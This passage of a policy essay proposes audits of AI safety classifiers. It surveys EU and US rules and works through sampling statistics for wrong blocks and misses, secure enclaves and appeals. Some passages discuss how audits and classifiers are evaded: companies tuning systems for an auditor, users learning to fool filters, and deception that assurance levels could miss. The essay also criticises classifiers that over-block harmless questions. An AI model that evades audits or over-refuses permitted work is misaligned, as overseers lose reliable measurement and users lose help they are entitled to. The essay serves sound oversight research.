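The audits don't fill this gap very well. An auditor gives each obligation a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" conclusion. A positive conclusion on Article 15 means that the platform met its duty to report, which it can do even with a high error rate. The audits published since late 2024 mostly assess compliance and usually don't include the auditor's own measurement of wrong removals. EU rules allow auditors to test algorithms, so a regulator could press for such measurements without a new law.

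Since October 2025, Article 40 has also let outside researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data if they are studying systemic risks in the EU, including risks to free expression. Data about moderation systems and their decisions can qualify. The platform may object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to propose an alternative. The regulator then decides, whereas Edelman had no official to rule on N2H2's refusal.

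Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. Edelman might have qualified through Harvard, but Seth Finkelstein would not have because he worked alone.

The DSA's main limitation is that a chatbot isn't obviously a platform or a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold for the strictest duties, but those duties apply only once the European Commission designates a service. Those duties would fit the search feature better than a private conversation about chemistry. The Commission can investigate a chatbot that is part of a designated platform, as it did in January 2026 when it opened a case against X over its chatbot Grok. That case was about underblocking, because Grok had produced sexualized images.

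The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, appoint independent experts and require access to a model, including its source code. It has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Most of the large developers have also signed a code of practice that generally requires them to have independent evaluators test a model before release. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they can't find anyone qualified. They must also give some evaluators free access after release and promise not to retaliate against them for good-faith testing, though the promise covers only those evaluators.

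The code lists input and output filters among the measures developers can use to reduce risk, so developers' reports to the Commission should describe their safety classifiers. The public gets summaries at most. The code's test is also only whether such measures work against dangers like weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a developer that blocked every question about bacteria, including harmless ones, would do fairly well.

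### What American law requires

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators or give anyone outside the company a right to see a classifier, its policy or its logs.

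The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company lied about how well its weapons classifier worked, the attorney general could sue. The law probably wouldn't cover a false claim about how rarely the same classifier blocked harmless questions.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but it doesn't require an outside audit either. Both laws could lose force, since a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, as Pillsbury, another law firm, noted in June.

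The federal government's own arrangement is secret. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, 2026, directed officials to create a classified process, run by the National Security Agency, for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also directed them to create a way for developers to share models with the government before release. According to Latham & Watkins, the framework is expressly voluntary, and the order does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to.

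Officials had 60 days to write the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that matters a great deal to AISI. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. Ropes & Gray (2026) had warned more cautiously that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary terms.

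Nothing public suggests that officials will examine what classifiers block by mistake. The order is about what a model can do in a cyberattack, and an agency could test that with the classifiers switched off, without learning anything about them.

### Missed dangers and wrong blocks

The table sums up how far each route reaches.

| Route | Access to the classifier, its policy or its logs | Looks for wrong blocks? | What the public gets |
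|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI testing | Scores and policy details, if the company agrees | No sign of it | Mostly summaries |
| METR's October review | None directly, only an internal report | No | The full review |
| METR's embedded team | Potentially all three | Not its main task | METR's reports, with some redactions |
| DSA audits | All three, at designated services | Partly | A report without the confidential parts |
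| DSA researcher access | Whatever data the regulator approves | Yes, if the researcher asks | The research |
| EU AI Act and code | The model, and descriptions of safeguards | No | Summaries at most |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | No | The company's own documents |
| Executive Order 14409 | Unknown | No sign of it | No framework by mid-October |

Governments reasonably care more about missed dangers, since one successful weapons request could do more harm than a great many refused homework questions. But an auditor who measures only missed dangers gives the developer a reason to block more. A company can satisfy that auditor by lowering its blocking threshold, and the audit won't count the nurses and biology students whose questions the classifier then blocks. School filters developed under similar pressure from parents who complained about pornography.

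Counting wrong blocks would also help with security. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier it knew was too broad, and customers who are repeatedly blocked by mistake have a reason to switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who can drop them?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

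The criticism of METR's authority seems right. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, and it faces penalties for hiding things from them. If METR found that a classifier had failed and Anthropic disagreed, METR could publish its view but would risk losing its access.

The evidence on social ties is more mixed. Few people understand these systems well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked, studied or lived with people at the companies. But METR has criticized Anthropic in print several times, and Anthropic responded by giving it more access. That is decent evidence of independence so far, though METR agreed with most of Anthropic's conclusions about the current level of risk during that period. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator says that a valuable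 product is too dangerous to sell.

Financial ties can also bias an evaluator. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 the two announced a partnership to sell services built on Claude to businesses. An evaluator that makes money when customers trust Claude has some reason to be lenient.

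The DSA requires platforms to be audited. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but the law limits the resulting conflict of interest. An auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, can't take a fee that depends on the result, and has to stop after ten years in a row. The regulator gets the full report even if the public gets a shortened one. A platform can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

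Government institutes have the reverse problem. Taxpayers fund AISI, so no AI company can cut its budget, but a company can refuse to give it anything to test. The European Commission has both public money and a legal right to see the model. It would be the strongest of these inspectors if it used that right to examine classifiers, including what they wrongly block, and published its findings.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another possible source of pressure on the company. The trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. It may ask for an outside review of a risk report, but Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. A review commissioned by the trust would be more independent than one arranged by Anthropic's managers, because the managers could not quietly cancel it.

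Even a fully independent auditor needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because they rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or refute. She is probably right about the danger of losing control of AI, where researchers don't yet agree on what to measure. Her objection is much weaker when it comes to harmless questions blocked by mistake. An auditor could check a claim such as "This classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless biology questions" by taking a fair sample of questions and having a few biologists judge them, and a company could start publishing such figures now.

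## How could a hidden classifier be audited without being disclosed?

An auditor could check the error rates a company claims for its classifier without publishing the rules. The auditor would draw a random sample of the classifier's real decisions, ask independent judges which were wrong, and publish the error rates. A few cleared reviewers would read the rules on the company's premises. Companies and regulators already do most of these things separately, but there seems to be no public example of an audit that combines them for an AI safety classifier.

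### The company's own rules as the standard

The judges need a fixed standard, and the most practical one is the company's classifier policy at the time of each decision. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on audits in fields such as finance, pollution and nursing homes. It found that vague instructions tend to produce results that are hard to act on, and suggested asking whether a system breaks a particular law instead of "Is there bias?". For a classifier, the equivalent question is whether the policy in force that day forbade a given request.

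A company could pass such an audit with a terrible policy, as long as its classifier followed it. A new Illinois law has this weakness. From January 2028, it will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. The law also focuses on catastrophic risks, so auditors will have little reason to count mistaken blocks.

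The judges could partly solve this problem by deciding each case twice, once under the hidden classifier policy and once under the usage policy that customers can read. If 250 of 1,000 sampled blocks follow the classifier policy but stop requests that the usage policy allows, the auditor can publish that number. Customers would learn how much stricter the hidden rules are than the public ones without seeing the hidden rules. The number wouldn't show whether the extra strictness is justified, but biologists and regulators could then ask the company about it.

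### A record of what was running

A classifier's verdict depends on the policy, the weights, the thresholds and the order in which the checks run. The company would need to keep a copy of these for the period under audit, and log every decision with its score and the version that made it. It could keep updating the live system. A hash of the stored copy, taken at the time, would let the auditor confirm later that nobody had altered it. The auditor could also rerun some logged requests on the copy to see whether the verdicts match those in the log.

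This record also makes it harder for a company to tune its system for the audit. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform could fake fairness by changing just enough of its answers to the auditor to look fair without arousing suspicion. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), an interview with the former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage, discusses the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines could recognize an emissions test. A sample of past decisions largely avoids the problem, because the classifier made them for ordinary users before anyone knew which ones the auditor would pick.

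The auditor should choose which period to audit after it has ended, and without warning. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

A dishonest company could still leave embarrassing decisions out of the log. To check, the auditor could send a few hundred requests from ordinary accounts and see whether each one appears in the log with the result the account received. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least this kind of black-box access, partly because the results show how the system would behave in practice. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that an auditor with only black-box access can't study a system's input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. An audit like this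 one therefore needs the log as well, because it shows which filter made each decision.

### Counting wrong blocks

Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended similar sampling in January 2021, after automated software had removed a post about breast cancer symptoms. According to the digital-rights database CYRILLA, the board advised Facebook to continuously check a statistically representative sample of automated removals. Facebook would have run that audit internally, but an outside auditor would use the same arithmetic.

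Suppose that a classifier handles 10,000,000 requests in a month and blocks 60,000 of them. The auditor draws 1,000 of the blocks at random, and the judges decide that 400 were wrong. The best estimate is that 40% of all the blocks were wrong, which makes 24,000 harmless requests. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000) ≈ 0.03,

or three percentage points, which is about 1,800 requests. Roughly 24,000 people were therefore wrongly refused, or somewhat fewer if some of them tried more than once.

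Measuring this takes little reviewing because the judges find a mistake in one of every two or three blocked items they read. The total number of blocks hardly affects the margin of error. A sample of 1,000 would give almost the same three-point margin if the classifier had blocked 60 million requests.

### Counting misses

Misses are much harder to count because they are scattered among the 9,940,000 requests that the classifier allowed. Suppose the judges read a random sample of 5,000 of these and find two that the classifier should have blocked. Each sampled request represents 1,988 allowed requests, so the estimate is about 4,000 misses. But the judges could plausibly have found two by chance if samples of this size contained anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2 misses on average, so the total could be anywhere from about 500 to 14,000.

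| | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmless requests blocked | 24,000 | 22,200–25,800 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 40% | 37–43% |
| False positive rate | 0.24% | 0.22–0.26% |
| Harmful requests let through | 4,000 | 500–14,000 |
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 72–99% |

The judges can't tell from this sample whether the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests or 72%. To estimate the number of misses with the same relative precision as the number of wrong blocks, they would have to read about 1.5 million allowed requests.

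Sampling by score can reduce this work. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest is more likely to sample content with a high risk score, and it corrects for this by counting an item that was ten times as likely to be sampled one-tenth as much. Inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels.

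Auditors can overdo this. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, favoring high scores much more strongly made the margin of error almost three times as wide, because a few low-scoring items then carried enormous weight.

The method also has a more serious limit for safety classifiers, because a sample with no misses can still leave thousands undetected. Suppose 100,000 of the allowed requests scored just below the blocking threshold. The judges read 2,500 of these and find 90 misses, which gives a fairly good estimate of 3,600 in total, plus or minus about 700. They also read 2,500 of the other 9,840,000 allowed requests and find none. By the same rule of three that applies to web filters, that group could still contain nearly 12,000 misses. The judges would have to read about 30,000 low-scoring requests without finding a miss to lower that upper bound to 1,000.

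The harmful requests that the classifier misses and scores low matter a lot, because they probably include requests from people who have learned to fool it. An auditor could look for them using scores from a different model, which might not make the same mistakes. But an auditor can't measure how well a classifier withstands a determined attack by sampling ordinary traffic, so the attack tests that government institutes already run would still be needed.

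### Judges who disagree

The people judging the requests shouldn't know what the classifier decided. The auditor can mix the blocked and allowed requests and remove the verdicts, though judges may still guess that an alarming request was blocked. Three judges should label each request separately, with the majority deciding.

The judges will often disagree, and the auditor should publish how often. In the example, all three might call 330 of the 1,000 blocks wrong and 530 right. If the majority called half of the other 140 wrong, that would give the majority figure of 400. The estimated total of wrong blocks would then range from 19,800 to 28,200, depending on how the auditor resolves the disputed cases. That range is wider than the sampling error, so reading more requests would not help much. A list of the most disputed topics would help more, because the company could see where its policy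 is unclear.

Judges also make plain mistakes, which distort the estimate of misses far more than the estimate of wrong blocks. If they wrongly label one in every 1,000 harmless requests as harmful, they will report about five false misses among the 5,000 allowed requests, in addition to the two real ones. This raises the estimate from 4,000 misses to almost 14,000. If they misjudge 5% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones among those blocked, the estimate of wrong blocks rises only from 24,000 to 24,600.

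Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction for this. If *m* is the share of items that the judges label as violations, *f* the share of harmless items that they wrongly condemn, and *r* the share of real violations that they recognize, then

true share of violations = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With *m* = 0.14%, *f* = 0.1% and *r* = 90%, the formula gives about 4,400 misses. If *f* were really 0.12%, it would give half as many, and such a small error rate is hard to measure that precisely. When there are only seven apparent misses, it's simpler to have a panel of specialists reread them all.

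### User privacy

Real requests are often private, so the company should remove names and account details and let the judges read the requests only on its own machines, with no way to copy them. Users could have a right to opt out, but if people with sensitive questions opted out more often, the sample would miss the requests that classifiers are perhaps most likely to get wrong.

Language models could review much of the sampled content. Pinterest has a model label its samples and has people check a random subset, which cut the cost of labeling by about 95%. Dobi and colleagues found that models differed by more than ten percentage points in the share of violations they caught, so an auditor would have to test any model against expert judges first. The auditor should also avoid using the audited company's own model, which might share the classifier's mistakes.

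### Reading the rules on the company's premises

The judges need to see the rules for the topics they label, and a small team needs to see the whole policy and the thresholds. Otherwise the auditor could count the errors but not explain them. Each sampled block comes with a score, so the team can work out what a higher threshold would have done. Suppose it would have allowed 250 of the 400 wrongly blocked requests and 12 of the 600 correctly blocked ones. The company would then have refused 15,000 fewer harmless requests that month and let through 720 more harmful ones. That seems worthwhile if the harmful requests involve mild insults, but far too dangerous if they involve nerve agents.

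*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information a company can give an evaluator about its safeguards. At the lowest level, the evaluator gets a list of the safeguards. At the middle level, the evaluator also gets thresholds, accuracy figures and a description of how the filters fit together. The highest level adds direct access to the classifiers and the safety training data. The audit described here needs roughly the middle level, plus the policy and the log, but not a copy of the weights.

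Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator who has studied a classifier closely could leak its weaknesses or misuse them. They suggest temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a record of every file a reviewer opens. The auditor can also divide the work, so that someone labeling harassment never sees the rules on weapons. Casper and colleagues argue that such measures could make an auditor about as safe as an employee, and that employees may be the greater risk because AI companies keep hiring each other's researchers. This argument is good for trade secrets but weaker for detailed weapons rules, where any extra reader adds some danger, so very few people should read them.

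### Secret questions for a secret classifier

An auditor may also want to run its own set of difficult questions through the classifier, such as 2,000 written by nurses. The auditor would have to hide these questions from the company, which could otherwise correct the classifier's answers to them and fix nothing else. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that many proposals for secure audits protect the company's secrets but let the company see the auditor's tests.

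A secure enclave can protect both the company's model and the auditor's questions. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. It also issues a signed hash of the software it is running. The company and the auditor check the hash and approve the code. The company then sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the questions, over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

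In *Double Blind Evals* (2026), Trask, Messing and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a set of private questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI institute, described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), used only GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. The new test is much closer to a real audit because both sides had information to keep private.

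The audit still required some trust in Google, because the auditors couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and the ones in use.

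An enclave test would complement the sample of real decisions but couldn't replace it, since the auditor chooses its questions to be difficult.

### How much assurance, and at what price?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The costs are loose estimates.

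| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment, or faults in areas it didn't sample | $1 million or more |
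| AAL-3 | Years | Full access to all models and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. AAL-1 already allows auditors to switch a classifier on and off, which helps them find wrong blocks because they can see which harmless questions get an answer only when the classifier is off. The sampling audit is closest to AAL-2, since it relies on direct evidence and checks that the audited system is the one people use.

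This audit should cost less than a full AAL-2 audit because it covers only one part of the company. If three judges each spend five minutes on every one of 6,000 requests, the work would take 1,500 hours and cost $150,000 at $100 an hour. Biologists might charge more, and the company would also have to pay for secure rooms and staff time. A leading AI company could easily afford this every few months, but a small one might need a simpler audit with fewer judges.

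Ten judges working full time could finish in about 20 business days. The EU's code of practice treats that length of time as the minimum for most model evaluations, according to Charnock and colleagues, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

The company should pay for the audit, but preferably not directly. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when their fees came from a common fund instead of from the firm they were inspecting. They also cite studies showing that car owners who can choose their inspectors pick lenient ones. AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator or accreditation body could assign the auditors.

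Companies also shouldn't control an audit's questions or its report. Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, helped frame the questions for the audit of its own system. Its competitor HireVue required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could read its audit.

### What to publish, and for how long it holds

The public report should give the error rates with their margins, the share of disputed cases and the topics where wrong blocks are most common. It should also say what the auditor asked for and didn't get. The policy, the thresholds, the requests themselves and a detailed breakdown of misses can stay secret.

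Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. Illinois's law is weaker because it gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted audits, although companies must keep them for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026).

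An audit describes one version of a classifier, so a yearly audit could be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse or lose their standing when something important changes, but they say experts haven't agreed on what counts as important. For a classifier, sensible triggers would be a new policy, retraining or a changed threshold.

Small improvements will be hard to confirm. If each audit samples 1,000 blocks, a fall in the share of wrong blocks from 40% to 37% could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is more than four percentage points. A company that wanted credit for a modest improvement would have to pay for larger samples.

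### An appeal for the person who was blocked

An error rate doesn't help a nurse whose question a classifier blocked. She needs a notice that a classifier blocked it, a button to contest the decision, and a human reviewer who knows enough medicine to judge the appeal. A criminal could also appeal, so the company would have to limit repeated appeals and keep its explanations short on dangerous topics.

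Successful appeals also need to change the classifier. Popular Science's *Facebook’s automated image removal system is flawed, says Oversight Board* describes how Meta wrongly added a Colombian cartoon about police brutality to a bank of forbidden images, so its software removed every copy. 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the board. To correct a classifier, a company would have to add the contested requests to its training data. The next auditor could then test whether similar questions get through.

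Some people appeal much more readily than others. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of poor and minority neighborhoods report fewer problems with their streets, but they also cite a study in which complaints about nursing homes predicted what inspectors later found. An auditor could therefore use appeals to choose topics for extra sampling and estimate the overall error rate from the random sample.
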